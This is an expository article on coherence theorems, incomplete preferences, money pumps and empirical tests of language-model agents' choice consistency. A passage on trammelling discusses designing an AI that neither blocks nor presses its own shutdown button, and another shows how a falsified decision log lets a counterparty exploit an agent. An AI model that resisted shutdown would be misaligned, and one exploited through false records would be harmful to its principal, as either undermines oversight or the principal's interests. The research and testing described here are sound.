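Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility or else be liable to make dominated choices, although writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" show this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem identify which preferences fit the expected utility formula, but they don't address losses. The Dutch book theorem does address losses, but it constrains only the agent's probabilities, so an agent can satisfy it and still leave two hotels unranked.

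The closest candidate is the Complete Class Theorem. It says that a policy, which specifies what an agent does after each thing it might observe, is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some probabilities that give every possible circumstance a positive chance. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments are meant to establish completeness, but Thornley points out that they aren't theorems, since they depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses, and his rule violates one of them.

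Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that he could supply the missing assumptions himself. If an agent had cyclic preferences, he would charge it a penny for each swap. If it had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. Adding the Complete Class Theorem would then give a coherence theorem after all.

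Thornley answered that the penny pump rules out cyclic preferences but doesn't establish transitivity, and that an agent following his rule would refuse the swap that completed the pump. The theorem's proof also doesn't apply if preferences are incomplete, because it starts by listing the utility of each policy in each circumstance, and an agent with incomplete preferences has no single utility number to list.

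Yudkowsky then said that a rock isn't dominated either, because it has no preferences, and asked for an example of a powerful system that acts in some definite way, doesn't maximize expected utility, and still isn't dominated. Thornley replied that a rock can count as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. He also described a capable agent with a gap in its preferences between A and B, but didn't say what the agent would do.

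Let A and B be two rooms, and let A+ and B+ be the same rooms for 10 dollars less. Offered A, A+ and B, the agent sometimes picks A+ and sometimes B. Offered A+, B and B+, it sometimes picks A+ and sometimes B+. If the agent ranked every pair, its first set of choices would mean that A+ and B were tied. B+ would then beat A+, because it is the same room as B for less, and the agent would never pick A+ from the second set. So no complete ranking fits both sets of choices, yet the agent never picks a room when the same room is available for less.

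Thornley is right about what the theorems say, but it is less clear how much the difference matters in practice. One participant in the discussion objected that an agent with a single gap behaves almost exactly like one that maximizes expected utility. Thornley agreed but added that an agent can have any number of gaps, and that an agent with many may behave quite differently.

Gaps in an agent's ranking also make the agent harder to vet. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Cajueiro and Ribeiro, 2025) shows that without completeness, it is computationally hard to test whether a set of choices fits any preference. The test may need infinitely many observations.

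### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Thornley's rule prohibits certain choices. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a full decision procedure called Dynamic Strong Maximality. It extends Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices, from Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*.

The usual rule for incomplete preferences removes any option if the agent prefers another to it. Bradley's rule also removes anything the agent considers exactly as good as a removed option. Suppose an agent prefers C to B, is indifferent between A and B, and hasn't ranked A against C. The usual rule leaves both A and C, while Bradley's leaves only C because A is no better than B, which the agent has already rejected.

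For some preferences, this would remove every option. Bradley proves that at least one option always remains if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent. This means that if each option in a chain is at least as good as the next, the agent doesn't prefer the last to the first. The condition rules out cycles but is weaker than transitivity. The gaps in an agent's preferences can be filled in to give a complete, transitive ranking exactly when the preferences meet this condition.

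Petersen applies the rule to whole plans and adds a look back at earlier choices. At each offer, the agent does the following:

1. It lists the plans still open and what each leads to.
2. It removes every plan to which it prefers another open plan, then every plan exactly as good as a removed one, and repeats this until nothing more drops out.
3. It looks back at each earlier offer. If one of the remaining plans would have failed step 2 there and another would have passed, it removes the one that would have failed.
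4. It picks any plan that is left and takes the next step of that plan.

In the hotel example, the agent starts with three plans, which lead to A, B and A−. It removes A− because it prefers A, and can then pick either of the others. Suppose it picks B and makes the first swap. At the second offer, only B and A− are available. Step 2 removes neither, because the agent doesn't rank them. But the agent removed A− and not B at the first offer, so step 3 removes A−, and the agent keeps B.

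Without step 3, the agent could still accept A− and lose 10 dollars, but it would meet the weaker of Petersen's two standards of safety. By this standard, an agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. Petersen calls an agent opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss, or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences allow it to. An agent that uses Bradley's rule without looking ahead or back is unexploitable when no chance is involved. But so is the coin-tossing agent that loses 2.50 dollars on average, so builders should require opportunism.

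Petersen proves that Dynamic Strong Maximality makes an agent with Suzumura-consistent preferences opportunistic. The assumptions depend on how the agent plans.

| Situation | How the agent plans | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No chance events | Picks the best plan afresh at each offer, or reasons backwards from the last offer | The agent knows the offers |
| Chance events | Picks the best plan afresh at each offer | Its preferences stay the same; it values a plan by what it does in each contingency; the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards |
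| Chance events | Reasons backwards from the last offer | The same, except that the chance of an event may depend on the agent's later plans |

That last difference matters if a broker can predict the agent. Suppose a broker makes a generous first offer only to agents it expects to accept a bad second one. The chance of getting the first offer then depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards, so an agent that picks the best plan afresh each time loses its guarantee, while one that reasons backwards keeps it. But Petersen shows that backward reasoning isn't enough by itself, since an agent that uses it with Bradley's original rule can still miss a sure gain.

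### Whether the gaps survive repeated choices

Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to build an AI system that doesn't rank being shut down against staying on, so that it won't spend resources on pressing or blocking its own shutdown button. This wouldn't work if a long series of choices made the system behave as if its preferences were complete, an effect Petersen calls trammelling. A trammelled booking agent would end up acting on a ranking of hotels that nobody chose.

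*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that incomplete preferences tend to become complete, the opposite of what Wentworth had argued four years earlier. In its example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza and accept a swap only if both prefer the new topping. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but don't rank anchovy against either.

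John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They could do better by signing a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. Suppose these probabilities lead them to swap mushroom for anchovy in 10 more cases out of 100, and anchovy for pepperoni in 10 more. They then end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni in 10 more cases and mushroom in 10 fewer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any system with gaps of this kind in its ranking has an incentive to commit itself to a more complete one. They present the argument as an informal sketch.

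Thornley replied that the example depends on the veto rule. A pair that looked ahead would foresee both swaps and make at least the first without any contract, so it wouldn't be left with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni. He proposed the Caprice Rule, under which an agent looks ahead in this way. The agent rules out a sequence of trades if another available sequence is better by at least one of its utility functions and worse by none, and picks freely among the rest. An agent that doesn't look ahead might miss the pepperoni, but it wouldn't know it, so it would have no reason to change its preferences.

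Wentworth objected that real agents fall between these two cases, because they plan for the future but don't know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered by treating the uncertainty as part of the option. If the agent would swap anchovy for pepperoni, and thinks it has an even chance of being able to, then choosing anchovy now means choosing an even gamble between the two. Whether or not the agent ranks that gamble against mushroom, it doesn't knowingly choose something worse.

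This reply protects an agent that has at least some model of future offers. It does less for one whose preferences somebody else sets in advance, such as a developer who trains a short-sighted agent and knows roughly what offers it will meet. Thornley accepts that such a developer may gain by filling in the gaps, but only if some offers are likelier than others. Suppose the agent picks A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. Half the time, choosing B would have led to an offer of A+, so picking A was a mistake. The other half, choosing A would have led to B+, so picking B was a mistake. The chance of a mistake is

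$$0.5\,p + 0.5\,(1-p) = 0.5$$

whatever $p$ is, so always picking the same hotel doesn't help. If the odds are 60 to 40 instead, always picking B reduces the chance of a mistake to 40%. Looking ahead would remove it altogether.

Wentworth also suggested that the Caprice Rule still completes an agent's preferences, but more slowly, because each arbitrary choice restricts later ones. Thornley conceded that this happens to some extent, but said the process might take a very long time or never finish.

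Petersen argues that the effect is limited under his own rule. If the agent knows what offers may come, he says, its arbitrary choice of a plan doesn't amount to a new preference. A mule that can't compare hay with water may walk towards the hay, and we can then predict where it will end up, but it was free to walk either way. This argument is conceptual, but Petersen also has formal results for agents that meet offers they had never considered. No trammelling occurs if those offers only give new routes to the same outcomes, but some can occur if they bring new outcomes. Suppose the agent swaps A for B, thinks the trading is over, and is surprised by an offer of A−, which is worse than A. To avoid ending up worse off than it started, it must always keep B, so it acts as though it preferred B to A−.

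To bound this, Petersen sorts the outcomes into classes so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but none in different classes. If there are no chance events, and both preference and comparability are transitive, the agent is always free to choose among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. For example, if the quiet hotel and the central hotel are two classes, the agent can always choose between the best available deal at each.

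Wentworth objected that this merely moves the trammelling to the start. Once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete, and for a shutdown button he cares about how the agent behaves, not which other plans it could have picked. He and Petersen are largely judging the rule by different standards. Petersen agrees that his rule alone doesn't make a system safe to shut down, and says that Thornley's proposal adds further conditions for that. The disagreement matters much less for a booking agent, whose principal can accept either hotel and only wants to avoid paying extra.

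### Gambles between unranked options

Incomplete preferences cause different problems when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent scores hotels separately for quiet and location, and prefers one hotel to another only if the first scores higher on both.

| Option | Quiet | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel A | 10 | 0 |
| Hotel B | 0 | 10 |
| Hotel C | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 5 on average | 5 on average |

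The agent prefers the coin toss to C because 5 is higher than 4 on both scores. But it doesn't prefer either A or B to C. So it will pay to swap C for the toss, although it already knows it won't prefer the result to C.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) proposes an axiom called Negative Dominance, under which an agent may prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Agents with complete preferences satisfy this automatically. Lederman proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, Negative Dominance conflicts with independence, so a builder who leaves those options unranked can't require both. He also constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence.

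Either choice can expose the agent to a money pump. The agent with two scores satisfies independence, but a broker can sell it the coin toss for a dollar and then, whichever hotel comes up, offer to swap it back to C for another dollar. The agent doesn't rank C at that price against A or B, so it may accept and end up with C, 2 dollars poorer. Thornley's rule blocks the second swap because the agent has already turned down C at a lower price. A builder who gives up independence instead still has to rule out reversals like the Allais case, which a broker can also exploit.

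Francis and Gustafsson discuss another kind of case, opaque sweetening, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Suppose a coin toss that the agent can't see has settled which hotel each of two vouchers is for. If it landed heads, the left voucher is for hotel A and the right one is for hotel B. If it landed tails, it's the reverse. The broker then adds 5 dollars to the left voucher, which isn't enough to make the agent rank either hotel above the other.

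The left voucher seems better, because it gives the same chances of A and B with 5 dollars added. Stochastic Dominance supports this choice, since it requires an agent to prefer a gamble that gives the same chances of better outcomes. But whichever way the coin landed, the agent wouldn't prefer the left voucher's contents to the right's. A rival principle, Statewise Maximality, therefore allows it to take the right one. One argument for this is that the agent would have no preference if it knew the result of the toss, so it needn't have one now.

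Francis and Gustafsson reject that kind of argument and defend Stochastic Dominance. A principal has a practical reason to agree. Over hundreds of such deals, an agent that always takes the right voucher will get about the same mix of hotels as one that always takes the left, but 5 dollars less per deal.

Petersen already answers both questions in his results for chance events. He represents an agent with gaps in its preferences by a set of utility functions, and the agent prefers one option to another when every function gives the first a higher expected value. Such an agent takes the left voucher, but it also prefers the coin toss to hotel C, so it violates Negative Dominance.

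### If the record of declined offers is lost or false

Thornley's rule and Dynamic Strong Maximality both need an accurate record of what the agent could have had earlier. Neither Thornley's argument nor Petersen's theorems cover a faulty record, so what follows is an inference from how the rules work.

If the record is lost, the agent loses this protection. At the second offer, it sees only B and A−, which it doesn't rank, so it tosses a coin again. This could easily happen to a program that starts each session with an empty memory, or to a firm that runs several copies of an agent without a shared log. A broker could make the first offer to one copy and the second to another.

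A false record is worse, because it can turn a pump that works a quarter of the time into one that works every time. Suppose the agent holds A for 150 dollars, and a broker adds a false entry to its log that it turned down A for 140. Keeping A would now mean settling for something worse than an option recorded as declined, so when the broker offers B for 10 dollars more than its usual price, the agent takes it. If the broker can also delete entries, it then replaces all the entries about A with one recording that the agent turned down B at the usual price, and offers A for 170. The agent now has to give up B, and ends up with A for 20 dollars more than it first paid. A false entry can't make the agent choose an option when it prefers another one still open, but it can determine every choice between options the agent doesn't rank.

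The agent should therefore write its own log and never accept a counterparty's account of earlier offers. If that isn't possible, the builder can use the veto rule from the pizza example and let the agent swap only for something it prefers to what it holds. Each swap is then an improvement, so with transitive preferences the agent can't end up with anything worse than it started with, even if it remembers nothing. It must still know what it currently holds and what each swap really costs. It will also miss some gains, such as going from A to B and then to a cheaper room at A.

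## Testing an agent's choices for cycles and menu effects

Anyone who read the booking agent's rule could find the cycle in it. But many agents now run on language models, whose preferences nobody writes down. A tester has to infer them from the model's choices, which can change from one query to the next. The tester wants to know whether these choices form cycles or show menu effects (changes caused by order, labels or an irrelevant extra option), and how much a counterparty could earn from either.

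### Building the menus

The options should resemble what the agent will actually buy, with one or two features that the tester can vary. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used financial portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. Their grid of 170 portfolios gave over 14,000 pairs, from which they built menus that each target one kind of failure. For hotel rooms, the equivalent menus would be:

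- the same room at the same price under both labels, to show any bias towards a label or position;
- two rooms of which one is both better and cheaper, to show whether the agent makes dominated choices;
- three rooms offered two at a time, to find cycles;
- two rooms offered alone and then with a third that is worse than both, to show whether an irrelevant option changes the choice.

These menus force the agent to pick something, so the tester still needs small price changes to find the pairs it leaves unranked. But an agent may overlook a discount because it is small, so the tester should check that it reliably takes the same discount when choosing between two otherwise identical rooms.

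The number of queries grows quickly. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) compared all 1,225 pairs of 50 items, using four wordings and both orders for each pair. Taking ten samples of each version would require 98,000 queries per model.

### Swapping order and labels

Language models often favour whatever comes first in a list, so each menu has to run in both orders. Suppose an agent picks hotel X 95% of the time when X comes first, and hotel Y 73% of the time when Y comes first. The natural logarithms of these odds are about 3 and 1. Half their difference is X's advantage once position cancels out, and half their sum is the advantage of coming first:

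$$\tfrac{1}{2}(3-1) = 1 \qquad\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(3+1) = 2$$

So the agent does value X more, but position matters twice as much as the difference between the hotels.

Buchanan and Foster use the corrected figure when they look for cycles. This is the right way to measure what a model values, but it can make a deployed agent look safer than it is, because a counterparty that controls the list won't average over both orders. In this example, the counterparty can sell either hotel by listing it first. A builder should look for cycles twice, once with corrected figures and once with each menu in the order that suits the counterparty.

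### Telling noise from real cycles

The tester should ask each question many times, using a fresh session for each query and the same settings the agent will have in use. These include temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word. For models whose internal scores they couldn't see, Buchanan and Foster mostly used between 20 and 50 queries per menu. Twenty is too few if two options are close, because a 60% share then has a standard error of 11 percentage points and the tester can't tell it from a tie.

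Even exact percentages need interpreting. An agent may have one ranking and make random mistakes, or it may switch between several rankings, each of them consistent. Some patterns fit neither explanation:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority choices form a cycle | Fits one ranking with independent noise | Fits a mixture of consistent rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 94% | No | Yes | Yes |
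| 80% | 80% | 70% | No | No | Yes |
| 80% | 80% | 55% | No | No | No |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | Yes | No | No |

If there is one ranking with independent noise, the agent should choose A over C at least as reliably as it chooses A over B or B over C, because A and C are further apart. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. Weak stochastic transitivity only requires that the majority choices don't form a cycle. A mixture of consistent rankings has to satisfy

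$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) - P(A \text{ over } C) \le 1$$

for every way of assigning the letters. The 67% pattern arises if the agent uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, which is how the company board's votes formed a cycle.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, applied the weak condition and the mixture condition to 60,000 choices that ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models made between simple gambles. For each set of choices, they calculated how much better or worse each condition explained the data than a statistical model that allowed any pattern. They found substantial evidence of intransitive choice in only 11 instances, all from versions trained for chat or to follow instructions. These Llama models are old now, but the same method can be used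 to test newer ones.

An agent with noisy choices can lose money even if its preferences contain no cycle. Suppose an agent offered a swap between A and B, for a small fee, chooses A 80% of the time. If it holds A, a broker can keep offering B until the agent accepts, which takes five offers on average. Getting it to swap back takes another 1.25 on average, and the agent then has A again but has paid two fees. A builder can prevent this by storing the agent's first answer, or the majority of several answers, and reusing it whenever the same offer comes up. This won't help against a real cycle, because the stored answers would form the same cycle, so builders need to know which problem the agent has.

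### Putting a price on the violations

When an agent's preferences cycle among separate options such as hotels, the tester can raise the fee for each swap until the agent refuses. With fees in whole dollars, the booking agent will pay up to 9 dollars to swap A for C, 10 to swap C for B and 10 to swap B for A, so one round of the cycle can cost it 29 dollars.

Agents that buy varying quantities at varying prices need a different method, which economists developed for household shopping. Let $p^t$ be the prices at purchase $t$ and $x^t$ the quantities the agent bought. Then $p^t \cdot x^s$ is what the goods in purchase $s$ would have cost at the prices of purchase $t$. If

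$$p^t \cdot x^s \le p^t \cdot x^t$$

the agent could have afforded $x^s$ but bought $x^t$, so it has revealed that it holds $x^t$ at least as good as $x^s$. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, says that if a chain of such comparisons leads from $x^t$ to $x^s$, then $x^t$ must not have been strictly cheaper than $x^s$ when the agent bought $x^s$.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains all of them. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that if an agent's purchases satisfy GARP, no other test of the same purchases can show that they are inconsistent with maximizing utility.

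GARP only gives a yes or no, so Afriat also proposed an index of how far a buyer falls short. It counts a comparison only if the other goods would have cost at most a fraction $e$ of what the agent spent:

$$p^t \cdot x^s \le e \,(p^t \cdot x^t)$$

Afriat's index is the largest $e$ between 0 and 1 at which no violations remain. If violations remain at some value of $e$ but not at any smaller value, the index is that value. An index of 0.95 means roughly that the purchases are consistent if we allow the buyer to waste 5% of each budget.

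The money pump index instead measures what a counterparty could earn. For a cycle of purchases $1, 2, \dots, m$, with $x^{m+1}$ standing for $x^1$, it is

$$\text{MPI} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} p^i \cdot (x^i - x^{i+1})}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} p^i \cdot x^i}$$

Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, works through an example with three goods and three purchases. At each set of prices, the three orders would have cost the following:

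| Prices at | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase 1 | **11** (bought) | 8 | 15 |
| Purchase 2 | 7 | **9** (bought) | 8 |
| Purchase 3 | 12 | 13 | **15** (bought) |

At purchase 1, the buyer spent 11 dollars on order 1 when order 2 cost 8. At purchase 2, it spent 9 on order 2 when order 1 cost 7. These two purchases contradict each other, and a broker could earn 3 + 2 = 5 dollars from them. The data contain three violating cycles:

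| Cycle | Broker's profit | Spending in the cycle | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 20 | 0.250 |
| 2, 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 24 | 0.125 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 | 35 | 0.200 |

The mean is about 0.192. Because each profit is divided by the spending in its own cycle, the cycle between purchases 1 and 2 has the highest index, even though the cycle through all three purchases costs the buyer the most money. For the same data, Afriat's index is 7/9, or about 0.78, because the contradiction between purchases 1 and 2 lasts until $e$ falls below that value.

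Economists usually report the mean or median over all cycles. Someone protecting an agent should care more about the maximum, since a broker will choose the most profitable cycle. The maximum is also easier to compute. Just 25 purchases allow over a trillion cycles of length ten, and calculating the exact mean is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient for large data sets. Kader estimates the mean by sampling sets of cycles from which all the others can be built. For 396 households with inconsistent purchases, the estimates were close to those from cycles of at most four purchases, so a tester who checks only short cycles probably misses little.

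A GARP test misses some losses. Suppose an agent buys one unit of printer paper when the price is 1 dollar a unit and two units when the price is 2 dollars, because its budget was larger the second time. These choices satisfy GARP, since the agent couldn't have afforded two units the first time. But a broker with some paper in stock could supply both orders for 5 dollars, buy two units at the low price and one at the high price for 4 dollars, and keep 1 dollar. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, define the total money pump as the most a broker could earn by reordering purchases this way. In Kader's example it is 7 dollars.

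They prove that the total money pump equals the least the buyer must have overspent, whatever its utility function, if it could have moved money freely between purchases. They also show that the broker can earn the same long-run average profit without predicting individual purchases as it would if it had known everything in advance, provided it knows how often each price and each order occurs. An agent with stable habits is therefore a fairly easy target.

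Both indices depend on the test as well as the agent. Afriat's index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if two orders cost exactly the same, although Andrews shows that drawing the prices at random avoids this. The money pump index doesn't have that flaw, but it can jump when a purchase changes slightly. A test can also be too easy. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 averaged over 0.997 on Afriat's index, but the test had only two goods and few budgets. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) report that only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP in a harder test with three goods and 50 budgets, and that the average index across all 154 was 0.87. A tester should run a program that chooses at random from the same menus. If that program also scores well, a good score is only weak evidence that the agent chooses consistently.

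### What the tests have found in language models

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models from six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each model had to choose a portfolio by producing a single token, the unit of text that a language model generates at each step. The researchers scored six properties, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Property | What they tested | Range across the models |
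|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Does the model answer with one of the labels on offer? | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Does it treat two identical portfolios alike? | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Does it favour a portfolio with a higher return and less risk? | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | If one portfolio gradually improves, does the model's preference pass through a tie? | 1.000 for all |
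| Transitivity | Do choices from separate pairs fit one ranking? | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Do the odds between two portfolios stay the same when a worse third one appears? | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models did well when the portfolios themselves differed. The perfect score for monotonicity means the models were always more likely to choose the better portfolio, though they could still occasionally choose the worse one. Four models had no cycles. The lowest score for transitivity was 0.857, for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, which means that about one in seven of the triples that could reveal a cycle did. (The paper's text gives the minimum as 0.957, but its table gives 0.857.) A broker needs only one cycle to exploit an agent, so 0.857 is a poor score for an agent that trades.

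All of the models were risk averse, but the most risk-averse was nearly four times as risk averse as the least. If one portfolio returned 8% with a standard deviation of 20% and another returned 12% with a standard deviation of 35%, the most risk-averse model should choose the first and the least risk-averse the second. Both models could be consistent in their choices, but at most one would choose what a given principal wants.

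Menu effects were much larger. If $D$ is the change in the log odds between two portfolios when a third appears, the score for independence of irrelevant alternatives is

$$\frac{2}{1 + e^{|D|}}$$

A score of 0.920 means the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, and a score of 0.122 means they changed by a factor of about 15. A 15-fold change could make two portfolios equally likely to be chosen if the model had favoured one by 15 to 1, but it would rarely affect the choice if the model had favoured one by 1,000 to 1. A counterparty can therefore profit from a decoy mainly when the model's odds between the real options are already close.

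Buchanan and Foster consider the failures of reflexivity harmless, since a model that chooses between identical portfolios gets the same thing either way. But they say that the bias towards a position also appears among nearly identical options, where it could cost money because a broker could list the slightly worse deal first. They suggest that this bias and sensitivity to a third option are closely related. Their table only weakly supports this, with a correlation of about 0.24 across the twelve models, so a builder can't use one test as a substitute for the other. For example, Google's Gemma 2 treated identical portfolios fairly evenly but scored 0.327 with a third option, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000 with identical portfolios and 0.802 with a third option.

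The study's two main limitations are that portfolios with two numerical features are easier to compare than most purchases, and that a model answering with a single token cannot reason first. Reasoning may help, as Andrews cites work by Tak and colleagues (2026) in which models that reasoned longer satisfied the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms more often, although violations were widespread. Wording also matters, as the transitivity score of Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) fell from 0.957 to 0.901 when Buchanan and Foster rephrased the question in neutral terms.

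### How consistent choices can still contain cycles

Chawla and colleagues' results were less reassuring. They asked seven open-weight models to choose the funnier of two jokes, which of two people a runaway car should hit, the more populous of two cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. They then tested whether each model's answers could come from a single ranking with independent noise. After controlling for wording and order, they rejected this explanation for every model on every set of questions.

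In one example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues think that AI models switch between several rankings, perhaps because they learned from many people with different values. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted the choices better, but for 8 of the 28 combinations of AI model and question set, it found essentially one ranking. The earlier test had ruled out one ranking with independent noise in those cases, so switching between rankings can't be the whole explanation.

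Other results make models look very consistent. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries. They fitted a utility to each outcome, and these utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting.

These findings are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Buchanan and Foster counted a violation only when the favoured option was reversed. Chawla and colleagues also counted cases in which the model kept the same favourite but favoured it less strongly than a single ranking would allow. The 80%, 80% and 70% pattern is therefore a violation only by the second measure. Google's Gemma 4 (31B) was in both studies and scored 0.968 for transitivity on portfolios.

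A ranking can also predict most of an agent's choices even when those choices contain many cycles. Suppose an agent ranks 50 options consistently, except that it chooses the worst over the best. The ranking then predicts 1,224 of its 1,225 choices, or 99.9%. But each of the other 48 options forms a cycle with the best and the worst, and a broker could use any of these cycles. A fit of 94% allows far more cycles. That fit is good for predicting what a model will usually choose, but it is weak evidence that the model is safe from a money pump.

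Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the models did better work for outcomes they preferred. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Independent models judged the work without knowing what the sponsor had promised. Work for an outcome that the model ranked highly won 51.2% of the time against work for one it ranked low, which is close to chance. Directly instructing the models to make an effort raised the win rate to 76.8%, so the judges could detect better work.

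A model can choose consistently between outcomes without working harder for those it chooses. This limits what a builder can infer from its choices, though it doesn't determine whether they are safe to trade on. If the agent will place orders through a booking system, the test should record the orders it places there as well as its stated preferences.

### Whether next-word prediction makes cycles inevitable

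The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that language models must have intransitive preferences that someone can exploit, so testing can only confirm this weakness. He reasons that choosing the words most likely to come next differs in structure from choosing the action with the most value.

The conclusion seems too strong for any particular set of offers. Within a single prompt, a model gives every label a score, and scores always form a transitive ranking, so cycles can arise only between prompts. Predicting words neither guarantees nor prevents consistent scores for the same hotel in different prompts, and four of the twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested had no cycles among their portfolios. The researchers also trained a model so that the odds of its answers closely followed a utility function they had chosen. Word probabilities can therefore represent utilities, at least for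 a narrow class of options.

No finite test can show that a model has no cycles, so Goldstein could still be right about the full range of possible prompts. A builder can avoid much of the problem by having ordinary code make the final choice. The model can extract each hotel's price, rating and location, and the code can then score the hotels and pick the highest. The choices will be transitive if the model describes each hotel separately and the code reuses that description for later offers, although the description could still be wrong.

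### Repairing the choices

Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper showed in 2025 that the danger exists in practice. According to Andrews, they constructed money pumps from language models' intransitive preferences and Dutch books from their incoherent probabilities, and proposed correcting the models' outputs afterwards. This correction leaves the model itself unchanged, so it protects the principal only if it is applied to every choice. It also requires overruling some of the model's conflicting answers, and consistency alone doesn't determine which answers the principal would want.

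Andrews proposes removing the inconsistency through training. A developer would give the model a budget and a set of prices, ask it to divide the money between goods, and repeat this with other prices. Training would then penalize the model by 1 minus Afriat's index. Nobody has to label correct answers, because the test only compares the model's answers with one another. The developer can also describe the same problem in several ways and count it as a violation if the model's choice changes with the wording.

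Andrews has proposed this penalty but hasn't trained a model with it. Aguiar and Kashaev object that the penalty could affect training in unexpected ways, that someone has to decide how heavily to weight it, and that Afriat's index is sensitive to the design of the test.

Aguiar and Kashaev instead used GARP to generate training data. They simulated 50,000 consumers whose purchases satisfied it, and trained Chronos-2, a forecasting model from Amazon, on those purchases. Its errors in predicting what real people bought fell by 31% for the next purchase and by 17% to 18% over longer periods, so a model can learn useful patterns from consistent purchases. But Chronos-2 only forecasts other people's choices, so the result doesn't show that such training would protect an agent from money pumps when it makes its own choices.

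Buchanan and Foster did test a model's own choices before and after training. They started with Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B) and gave it a target utility for a portfolio with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$$

A larger $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. One version of the model was almost indifferent to risk, with $\beta = 0.0001$, and the other had $\beta = 0.0045$. The training adjusted each version until its log odds of choosing one portfolio over another matched the difference in their utilities. It also penalized cycles, bias towards a label, and changes in choice caused by a worse third option.

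| Property | Before training | $\beta = 0.0001$ | $\beta = 0.0045$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Transitivity | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

On menus that weren't in the training data, the estimated values of $\beta$ were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster say that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but each target is more than three of their reported standard errors from its estimate. The estimates are still close enough to show that a principal can largely choose a model's attitude to risk, at least for portfolios.

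Making the model safe from exploitation was harder. The more risk-averse version became less transitive than the original, with cycles in 5 of 120 triples. It also became more sensitive to a third option. An earlier form of training, with fewer penalties for menu effects, had left independence of irrelevant alternatives at only 0.587 for the risk-averse target and 0.355 for the other. Training a model to have the right preferences can make its choices easier to manipulate, so a builder has to rerun every test after such training, on new menus and in both orders.

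## Testing an agent's probabilities for bets that lose for certain

An agent whose preferences contain no cycles can still lose money for certain if its probabilities are inconsistent. In the rain example, the mistake is easy to see because 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain add up to more than 1. An agent that quotes odds on dozens of related events can make mistakes that are much harder to see, but a computer can often find them.

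### De Finetti's theorem as a test

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published the theorem behind the test in 1937. He showed that, for a finite list of events, the agent's stated probabilities all fit a single probability distribution if and only if no combination of bets priced at those probabilities makes the agent lose whatever happens. Probabilities that fit a single distribution are called coherent.

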